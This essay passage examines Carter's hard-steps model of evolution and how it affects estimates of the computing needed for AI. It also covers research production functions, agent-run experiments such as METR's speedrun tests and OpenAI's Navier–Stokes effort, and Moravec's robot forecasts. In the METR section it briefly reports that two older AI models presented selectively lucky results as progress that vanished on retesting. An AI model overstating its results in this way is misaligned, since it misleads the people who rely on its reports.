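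A bigger doubt is whether these animals' minds could be extended to human level. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but its methods do not carry over to most other tasks. An octopus brain might likewise be impossible to extend to human level. According to Mussini, the difference between people and other animals is open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one made. No other living species has it, so convergence cannot show that this final stage was easy.

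The fact that we are the only species on Earth with technology doesn't show that the search was hard, either. The first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. People have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether our species caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

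### The timing of human evolution

Timing offers evidence about the stages that happened only once. Carter noticed that life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, while the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution and the physics of stars have no obvious connection, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve is probably either much shorter or much longer than the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early in the Earth's history. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time, and the rare successes would often come late. Carter concluded that it is much longer and that civilisations like ours are "exceedingly rare".

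In his model, evolution must complete n hard steps. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet can support life. Each step has a small, constant chance of happening per unit of time, and all other steps are quick by comparison. The chance of completing every hard step by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the proportion of successful planets that finish by time t is

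(t/T)^n.

On average, the n hard steps finish at T × n/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The time left on Earth is therefore a clue to the number of hard steps. In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the estimate of the remaining time to about a billion years, because the Sun is growing brighter. Carter then raised his estimate of the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

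The table applies the formula to a planet that is habitable for 5.5 billion years. It gives the average habitable time left after success, and the chance that a successful planet has at least 1.1 billion years left, as Earth did on this estimate.

| Hard steps | Average time left | Chance of finishing as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
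| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |

The 21% for seven steps matches a figure from Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom use to argue for fewer than eight hard steps. That is a weak basis for a limit, since events with a one-in-five chance are common. But the model does rule out hundreds of hard steps, so luck could not have sped up evolution at every stage from the first cell to the human brain.

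The model gives no such limit on how hard each step was. Hanson showed why with a lock-picking example. A burglar has to open five locks by random guessing, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. He has one hour for all five, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In a typical success the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three look about equally difficult.

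By the same formula, roughly one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the hardest lock took a million years to open on average, only about one attempt in a trillion would succeed, yet the successful burglars would report much the same times. The dates of evolution's steps are like those burglars' times. A step that normally takes 10 billion years and one that normally takes 10^100 years would leave the same record on the planets where people exist to study it.

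In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used a Bayesian calculation to estimate how long four transitions would normally take, based on when they happened on Earth. The transitions were the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. Their priors gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the expected wait. They proved that the likelihood of the observed dates never falls to zero, however long the expected waits become. The calculation suggested that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

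That result depends heavily on the priors. The dates cannot rule out enormous waiting times, so the probability assigned to them comes largely from how much the researchers gave them at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that a very conservative prior would reverse the conclusion. Evidence that the transitions happened much earlier or more than once would also reverse it, as would an explanation for the delays that does not involve chance.

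### Other explanations for the delay

Mills and colleagues suggest that each major transition on the way to intelligence may have followed fairly easily once the environment allowed it. Carter could think of no reason for a long delay on Earth, so he rejected the possibility that intelligence normally evolves quickly. Geologists can suggest several reasons, including a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest human settlements, people cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though less of it.

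If some steps towards human intelligence could begin only when oxygen reached that level, their window opened 400 million years ago and will close in about a billion years, so we appeared 29% of the way through. The formula gives a 29% chance of appearing this early if one of those steps was hard, 8% if two were and 2% if three were. Carter inferred hard steps from our late arrival, but we arrived fairly early in this shorter window. A single hard step is still quite possible.

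Mills and colleagues also question whether the transitions usually listed as hard steps were unique, since evidence of repeated origins may have disappeared. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a single event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know about this second capture.

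Other transitions may have happened only once because the first success prevented a second, so a single occurrence does not show that a transition was improbable. Early life, for example, could have consumed or outcompeted any new life that formed, and the oxygen it later released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also needs the environment to change at the right time. If most planets never build up oxygen, intelligent life would still depend on luck, but in geology rather than biology. That would matter a great deal to someone looking for aliens, but less to an engineer, who does not have to wait for oxygen to build up.

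Another weakness of the model is that, in its simplest form, it assumes that completed steps are never undone. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added disasters that undo earlier steps. A successful planet then has to finish all its steps before the next disaster, so its hard steps can come in quick succession. Earlier estimates may therefore have put the number of hard steps too low, and a short gap between two transitions is no longer strong evidence that the second was easy.

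### Whether the last step was hard

For AI, which steps were hard matters more than how many there were. Carter guessed in 1983 that the two hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If he was right about the second, evolution depended on luck in the area where engineers have the most work to do.

Erdil argued against this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. On planets that complete all the hard steps, each step takes on average as long as the habitable time left after the last one, which for Earth is many hundreds of millions of years. Apes became humans within a few million years, which Erdil concluded was too quick for a hard step. Waits that short would be typical only if there were on the order of 100 hard steps, which is very unlikely given how much time Earth has left.

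We split from chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If five hard steps occurred in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given one took no more than 6 million years is about one in 200. But this assumes that the wait began with the split, when the wait for a hard step actually begins once everything it requires is in place. If the final breakthrough required an ape's brain and hands, the wait was short and Erdil is right. If it could have happened in any reasonably complex animal, the wait may have lasted hundreds of millions of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat intelligence this way, and measure its wait from the origin of sex at least 1.2 billion years ago. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly make the weaker claim that at most one hard step has occurred since our split from chimpanzees.

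The repeated evolution of large brains is some evidence for Erdil's reading, because it suggests that much of what human intelligence required evolved recently. However, the dates and the comparison with other animals cannot rule out that the final stage of human evolution included one lucky step.

### How much to raise the estimate

Erdil also estimated the size of the correction. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, he started from a model of Hanson's in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after about six hard steps. Multiplying the evolution anchor by 10^20 would give 10^61 FLOP. Erdil thought this far too high. He drew on the AI researcher John Schulman's point that running N separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search N times as long, since separate searches cannot build on each other's results. Erdil concluded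 that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which puts the total between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

Carter's formula shows roughly why the difference is so large. With n hard steps, making a search k times as long multiplies its chance of success by about k^n, as long as that chance remains small. To make up for odds of one in 10^20, a search with six hard steps would have to be about 2,000 times as long, and one with three steps about 5 million times as long. A search with one hard step would have to be 10^20 times as long, because a single lucky event is as likely on 10^20 planets as on one planet that lasts 10^20 times as long. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it shows that the correction depends on the number of hard steps as well as on the rarity of success.

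The figure of one in 10^20 is very uncertain. Erdil noted that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets for each success could be arbitrarily large, in which case the correction would have no limit even if it depended only weakly on that number. Ahuja and Schmidt also report Erdil's argument that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved within the last 10 million years. That argument places the last hard step some 300 million years ago. But Carter's model predicts a long gap between the last hard step and the end of habitability, and makes no prediction about a long gap between that step and us. So the case for no correction again requires evidence that the final stage was easy.

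### Where luck could still be hidden

If the origin of life or of complex cells required luck, intelligence would be rare in the universe, but that would not make it harder to build. Engineers do not need to repeat those steps, so their estimates can leave out how unlikely the steps were. The same applies to luck with Earth's climate or orbit.

The first nervous systems are a more serious candidate for a lucky step. Neurons evolved before our lineage split from the octopus's, so later convergence can't show how much luck their evolution took. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons quite well, which suggests that neurons have no important properties we don't know about, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models may miss something subtle.

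They also describe a kind of luck that would not show up in the dates. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, but few designs can develop into something like a human brain. The first design to appear takes over the available niches and keeps better ones out. Most planets then get stuck with a poor design, while the lucky few develop at an ordinary pace. Engineers could get stuck on a poor design too, though they can abandon it more easily than evolution can.

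Gradual growth can also hide a sudden change. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with two parts, one that selection can improve step by step and another that does its job crudely. By extraordinary luck, a far better version of the second part appears and takes over the old connections. Selection then resumes making ordinary improvements. Fossil skulls would show steady brain growth, with no sign of when the improbable part appeared.

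How hard an improbable step would be for engineers to repeat depends on why it was improbable. In Carter's model, steps are hard because they improve fitness only in unusual ecological conditions. He calculated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had pushed steadily towards the present outcome. Engineers can supply that steady push by choosing the fitness function, so steps that were hard for this reason might be easy to repeat.

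Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a transition requires a particular combination of elements that have no benefit separately. With 100 such elements, each either present or absent, only one combination in about 10^30 works. A better fitness function would not help, because there is no partial progress to reward. They suggest that human language might have begun this way, if it depended on several genetic variants that were useless until they occurred together. Other researchers think that selection built language gradually, as it built the eye. If it did, selection could reward partial progress in the stage that separates us from other apes, and a designed search could too.

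## How many trials engineers need

Premise 3 compares an organism's life with an engineering trial, in which someone builds or runs a design and assesses it. Engineers can plan ahead, choose a goal, remember what failed, and copy designs from anywhere. But they have to pay for every trial, whereas an animal finds its own food. Premise 4 therefore depends on how many trials these advantages save.

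### What foresight and copying save

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much it helps to choose experiments well. Twenty AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, and could design experiments but not run them. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments on identical hardware, so differences in the results came from choosing and interpreting the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. GPT-4, from 2023, was about 30 times less efficient than the experts. Better judgment therefore made Claude Opus 5.5 roughly 85 times more efficient than GPT-4, though the margins of error are wide.

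Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much a clear goal helps. On four of the problems, they hid the scoring rule from two models, which had to guess what counted as success and build their own tests. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although with only four problems this could be chance. Engineers who want to build general intelligence are in a similar position, because they have no agreed score for it.

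The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much engineers gain from copying. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 record-breaking programs that 36 contributors had submitted by March 2026. These programs cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing techniques by a factor of 3.0, and inventions by only 1.6.

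In a follow-up that July, METR (2026) estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one. Animals have almost no equivalent of this kind of copying. But some of the effort that copying saves was spent earlier, by whoever ran the trials that produced the original technique.

Engineers could make more use of their failures. Two of the contest's leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest's public history lists only successes, so others may be repeating the same failed trials.

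METR put the total human effort at about 1,650 hours, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. That estimate leaves out the research behind the copied techniques and much of the thinking between attempts, which one contributor estimated at 500 hours.

### Moravec's four scenarios

On 28 March 1998, Moravec sent Hanson a simple model of what would happen if AI research had fewer people and bigger computers. In the model, a researcher and a baseline computer with support each cost $100,000 a year. The baseline computer runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, the price of computing power halves every year, and human-level AI needs a machine of 10^8 MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the field spends $200 million a year, and the baseline computer becomes fast enough in year 20.

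In the other three scenarios, a funder dismisses some of the researchers and divides the same $100 million a year for computers among those who remain, so each of them gets a sufficiently powerful machine sooner. The last two columns of the table follow from Moravec's figures.

| Researchers | Computing power each | Machine fast enough | Researcher-years by then | Total computing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
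| 1,000 | Baseline | Year 20 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 times baseline | Year 19 | 9,500 | 1/2 |
| 125 | 8 times baseline | Year 17 | 2,125 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 100 times baseline | Year 14 | 140 | 1/64 |

The dates are only for when the hardware is ready. To have the software ready too, each of the ten researchers would have to make discoveries 143 times as fast as each of the thousand. Moravec thought this was impossible because lucky discoveries take many attempts, or "lottery tickets". Suppose that AI needs a discovery that one researcher in 10,000 makes in a given year. The chance that somebody makes it is 86% in 20,000 researcher-years but only 1.4% in 140. Faster computers don't make up for this, because the small group also does much less computation in total before its deadline. Moravec expected commercial competition to lead to the best trade-off between faster computers and more researchers.

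We can roughly check premise 3 with these numbers. Kimura estimated that selection had accumulated about 10^8 bits of information since the Cambrian. The correction made earlier reduces this to 2 × 10^7. If each researcher runs a thousand trials a year, 20,000 researcher-years contain 2 × 10^7 trials. To rediscover all of that information in that many trials, engineers would need to gain one to five bits per trial. The group of ten would need 140 to 700 bits per trial.

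A test that only passes or fails a design yields at most one bit of information, and a measurement with 32 distinguishable results yields at most five. Most trials would yield less, and other estimates of the information gained through selection are higher, so engineers might need more trials. But they already know a great deal and do not need the genetic information for building organs such as the liver. A thousand researchers is therefore not absurdly few for the job, whereas ten would need implausibly informative trials.

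### The production function that Hanson wanted

In his last reply, Hanson asked for an economic production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. With that formula, the number of successes needed and the expected fall in hardware prices, one could calculate how many people to hire and when. He pointed out that if adding workers never reduced what each one achieved, the best plan would, oddly, be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. A million researchers would complete Moravec's 20,000 researcher-years in about a week.

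Economists have since written such formulas for AI. The version by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of today's algorithms, K is computing power for research, L is labour, and F combines K and L into total research effort. The constant θ sets overall productivity. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time.

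If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of AI research, attributes this to parallel efforts that duplicate each other. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that only labour matters. A million researchers are then only 32 times as fast as a thousand, and they need about seven and a half months instead of a week. Small groups do better under the same assumption, because they duplicate less work. Moravec's 500 researchers would make 67% of the necessary progress by their deadline, the 125 would make 30%, and the ten would make 7%. His conclusion about the ten holds even when extra researchers contribute much less than he assumed.

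### Research as repeated draws

Moravec's lottery tickets have a more exact counterpart in economics. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search through a fixed distribution of possible results. In this model, each trial is a random draw, researchers keep the best result so far, and basic research changes the distribution.

Suppose, for example, that a crop breeder's new varieties of wheat yield 5 tonnes per hectare on average, with a standard deviation of half a tonne, and that their yields follow a bell curve. The table gives the average yield of the best variety in a trial of N varieties, before and after basic research, perhaps in plant genetics, raises the average of new varieties by one tonne.

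| Varieties tested | Best yield | Best yield after basic research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 tonnes | 6.8 tonnes |
| 100 | 6.3 tonnes | 7.3 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 6.6 tonnes | 7.6 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 6.9 tonnes | 7.9 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 tonnes | 8.4 tonnes |

Each tenfold increase in the number of trials brings a smaller improvement than the last. Ten trials guided by better knowledge can beat a thousand without it. In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic knowledge sets the long-run rate of progress, and the amount of applied research determines only how closely practice keeps up with that knowledge.

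The same arithmetic makes Moravec's 10^18 trials less daunting. On a bell curve, the best of 10^18 independent draws lies about 8.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 2 × 10^7 lies about 5.4 above. Fifty billion times as many trials therefore raise the best result by about 3.4 standard deviations, a gain that better knowledge could also provide. But a single round of draws understates what evolution achieved, because each generation built on the survivors of the last.

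New knowledge also does not remove the need for trials. Evenson and Kislev (2005) applied their model to the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding crops to developing countries. They drew on the economist Zvi Griliches, who had called the hybridisation of corn the "invention of a method of invention". Each region still needed a breeding programme to find the varieties that suited it.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

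If researchers keep drawing from the same distribution, the Nth draw has a one-in-N chance of being a record, meaning the best so far. The first thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next thousand only about 0.7. To keep setting records at a steady rate, researchers have to increase the number of draws by the same percentage every year.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a search model to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. The explanation requires exceptional ideas to be much more common than a bell curve allows. In a Pareto distribution, which has this property, each record improves on the last by the same average percentage, whereas with a bell curve the improvements would keep shrinking.

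The economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020, as summarised by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

AI seems to follow the same rule. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so the same ability takes a third as much training computation as it did a year before. The leading laboratories' staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has grown only as fast as the resources used to improve it. The estimates are rough, and others put the efficiency gain as high as tenfold a year.

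The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial exception. METR found that contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain, and that this figure hardly changed as they cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. But the labour cost of each 1% gain had already jumped from about $200, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, to about $2,500. METR doubts that the later stability would hold over a wider range.

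These findings weaken Moravec's argument but don't refute it. He needed the total number of trials to be feasible, and it could be even if each step takes more trials than the last, as long as the goal is close enough. But nobody can estimate the remaining work by assuming that future steps will take as many trials as past ones.

### Whether computing power can replace researchers

Hanson's original question was whether a funder should replace researchers with computers. Economists would answer it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More computing power can largely compensate for fewer researchers if σ is above 1, but research needs the two in fixed proportions if σ is zero.

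Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more computing per employee as it became cheaper relative to salaries, so computing and labor look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which counts experiments close in size to the largest current AI models instead of raw computing power. Researchers may need experiments of that size, and these have become more expensive relative to a salary because the largest AI models have grown so quickly. With this second model, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

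Moravec's case depends on which of these models is right. In his first year, salaries and computers each take half the budget. Under the formula that Whitfill and Wu used, dismissing 99% of the researchers while keeping all the computing power would leave 35% of the research effort if σ is 2.58, but only 1% if σ is zero.

The data don't show which is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

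Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest how laboratories could improve it. A company could randomly assign researchers and computing power to its teams and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. It could more cheaply ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Economists can now write down the production function that Hanson asked for 28 years earlier, but they do not know one of its most important numbers.

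### From model wings to language models

Flight is the standard example of engineers achieving in few trials what took evolution vastly more animal lives. In late 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested about 200 small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel, which let them compare shapes without building a full-sized glider for each one. Two years later they flew a powered aeroplane.

However, the 200 models were only part of the work. The Wrights also needed gliders, propellers and an engine, and they learned from other inventors' failures. Their aeroplane had to do much less than a bird, which grows from an egg and finds its own fuel. And people choose flight as an example because engineers succeeded at it.

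A fair comparison would include problems on which engineers have done badly. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a plan for such a comparison and lists 32 candidate problems, including flying, jumping, pumping blood and performing the functions of a liver. For each problem, the research group intended to find out how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it and to double it. AI Impacts describes the project as unfinished and without results. Even if completed, it would measure progress in years rather than in trials.

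Spending is an indirect measure of trial and error in AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with their spending on the final training runs of their released models.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
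| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other work for every dollar it spent on a final run. That work included experiments at various scales, generating training data, and training models that it never released, so not all of the money went to failed trials. Whitfill and Wu assumed a very different ratio, with research using less computing than training. Using the wrong ratio would not bias their estimates if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

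Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from leading companies what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to confirm it.

Engineers can run more trials by experimenting on small models. If a result from a model a thousandth of the size carries over to the full one, the same computing power allows a thousand times as many trials. But METR notes that some of the biggest gains have come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale, which small experiments can miss. Laboratories can run more large experiments as their budgets grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although part of that goes to serving customers.

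### Trials run by machines

Moravec expected machines to take over more of the search, and by 2026 AI agents could run trials with little human help. METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent speedrun record. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting a few settings, and gained about 1%. At $10,000 in total, each variant cost roughly $15. At this price, 10^18 trials would cost as much as the world economy produces in 150,000 years, so cheap machine labour alone does not make premise 4 true.

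The agents were also limited by drawing from a narrow distribution. Two older models appeared to make progress, but they had selected lucky results, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the short length of the projects may explain this better than a limitation of the machines.

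OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem that September was far larger. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. If all the agents had worked throughout, they would have worked 880,000 hours, equal to 440 years of full-time human work, compared with 140 years for Moravec's ten researchers. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

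The effort resembled Hanson's plan of waiting for good hardware and then hiring an enormous workforce for a few days. OpenAI also took steps to reduce duplicated work:

1. It told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the equations never break down and others to look for a proof that they can.
2. It set easier problems alongside the main one. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that these break down.
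3. It then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.
4. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful findings and passed them between groups.

Ten thousand independent attempts on the first day could not have used the Euler result.

The agents also benefited from other people's search. They could read a stored copy of the internet. Their solution applies an outside force to the fluid, and Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already seen that this often-neglected force might make the equations break down. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and knowing of such rumours helps a searcher decide where to spend effort. The rumours were about work by Tristan Buckmaster and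 Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

Mathematics suits machine-made trials because a computer can check a finished proof exactly. OpenAI needed another 17 hours to translate this proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it. No exact test exists for whether a design will become generally intelligent. The agents also had to be highly capable before they could run useful trials, so their success supports premise 4 more for problems that come after advanced AI than for the problem of building it. Even with an exact test, using many agents did not guarantee success. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and reported solving only one, though it moved agents off the others once Navier–Stokes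 looked promising.

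## Whether technology replays the evolution of nervous systems

The number of trials engineers still need depends on how much of the work they have already done. According to Premise 5, they have done a lot of it, because technology has been repeating the evolution of nervous systems at about ten million times the original speed. Moravec calls this recapitulation, a term from embryology. In the 1860s the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel argued that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in order. Biologists later rejected this, since embryos of related species can look alike without passing through those adult forms. Machines may likewise resemble animals in some respect without going through the stages that produced those animals.

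### The factor of ten million

In 2000, Moravec explained the factor by comparing the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period with the memory of common large computers since about 1940. His last date for computers was a forecast.

| Animals | Neurons | Years ago | Bits of computer memory | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 570 million | A few hundred | 1940 |
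| First fish | 100,000 | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million | Millions | 1965 |
| Small mammals | Several hundred million | 220 million | 100 million | 1985 |
| Early primates | Several billion | Under 65 million | Several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | Tens of billions | 2000 |
| Humans | 100 billion | Present | 100 billion | 2005 |

Memory grew about as much in each decade as nervous systems had grown in each hundred million years. Dividing a hundred million years by ten years gives the factor of ten million. The factor is similar over the whole table, at 8.8 million (570 million years divided by 65 years), and ranges from about 6 million to 16 million between neighbouring rows.

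In an essay for the website Edge, Moravec used the mass of nervous systems instead. The largest had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while the power of new personal computers had doubled every year since the mid-1990s, or 15 million times as fast. But computing power for a given price had doubled only every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that, which gives factors of 10 million and 7.5 million.

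The animals' nervous systems also grew less regularly than the table suggests. Moravec meant to compare the largest nervous systems of each period, but the small mammals of 220 million years ago did not have the largest. By his account, the dinosaurs of that time had several billion neurons, and this number changed only slowly until they died out about 150 million years later. In a replay at ten million times the speed, computer memory would have barely grown for 15 years.

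### What the matching dates can prove

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will line up once someone rescales time. If nervous systems double every T₁ years and computer memory every T₂ years, the rescaling factor is T₁/T₂. Moravec's table covers about 28 doublings, which took 20 million years each in animals and 2.3 years each in computers. Bacteria that double every hour would grow from a few hundred cells to 100 billion in 28 hours, and the same reasoning would imply that they were repeating the evolution of the mind about 175 billion times faster than animals did.

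Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, and pointed out that a different ratio would leave the slope unchanged. But it would change which animal a computer corresponds to. At one bit per neuron, computers reach the human level in 2005. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's article alongside Hanson in 1998, put the brain's capacity at about 10^14 bytes, or some 8,000 bits per neuron. That ratio delays the human level by 13 doublings, to between 2018 and 2031 if memory doubles every one to two years. Premise 5 is about how far engineers have progressed, which the slope does not measure.

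Storage is also different from ability, and a second comparison in Moravec's article, based on robots, gives very different dates. He compared the electronic "tortoises" of about 1950, which steered around a light and recharged themselves, to bacteria. He compared the robot carts of about 1970 to the first animals with nervous systems, and a cart that took five hours to cross 30 metres in 1980 was "sluglike". In 2000 his own robots, which built detailed maps of their surroundings, had the computing power of a guppy, while computers had as many bits of memory as an ape has neurons.

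Moravec suggested a reason why complexity rises in both nature and technology. Simple designs face many competitors, whereas a design slightly more complex than any before it sometimes finds an unoccupied niche or market. This could well explain why both grow more complex, but it would not make the stages of one correspond to the stages of the other.

### The forecast of lizards, mice, monkeys and people

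A real replay should let people predict what comes next. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted four generations of general-purpose robots at ten-year intervals. By 2000 he had assigned each generation a level of computing power in MIPS.

| Generation | Dates given in 1991 | Comparable animal | Computing power given in 2000 | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Doing almost any simple chore it has a program for |
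| Second | 2010–2020 | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearsing tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec illustrated the stages with a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot would keep banging its elbow until someone moved the work elsewhere or fixed the software. A second-generation robot would gradually learn to use its other hand. A third-generation robot would discover the problem in a simulated kitchen before starting to cook, and a fourth-generation robot could also reason about what it was doing.

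In an April 1998 reply published alongside the exchange with Hanson, Moravec described this plan as four decades of robots that would very coarsely parallel 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, which is again ten million times faster. He expected robots to perceive and move as well as a lizard by 2010.

One early step came about when Moravec expected. In 2000 he predicted small robot vacuum cleaners that would find their own way around a home and return to a dock to recharge, and such machines went on sale within a few years. He expected cleaning robots with arms to follow, and then, perhaps by 2010, human-sized robots that could do almost any simple chore, but those did not appear.

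Lack of computing power does not explain the delay. Ordinary desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, and by 2012 Japan's K computer was about a hundred times as fast as Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec also raised his requirements. In 1991 he thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot the brainpower of a reptile, but by 2000 he thought it was enough only for a guppy.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

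By the autumn of 2026, robots could do some housework in homes they had never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

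Moravec had a stricter standard, which came from selling industrial robots. Customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they tolerated one mistake every six months. A household robot that did three chores a day would do about 550 in six months, so it would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. At 56%, it would fail more than once a day.

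Companies have started selling household robots and cleaning services anyway:

- **Robots for sale.** The company 1X was taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000. According to Salvador, owners can schedule a remote human expert to supervise tasks that the robot cannot yet handle by itself.
- **Cleaning services.** Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that cleans homes with humanoids, and Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gave a price of €26 an hour for such a service.
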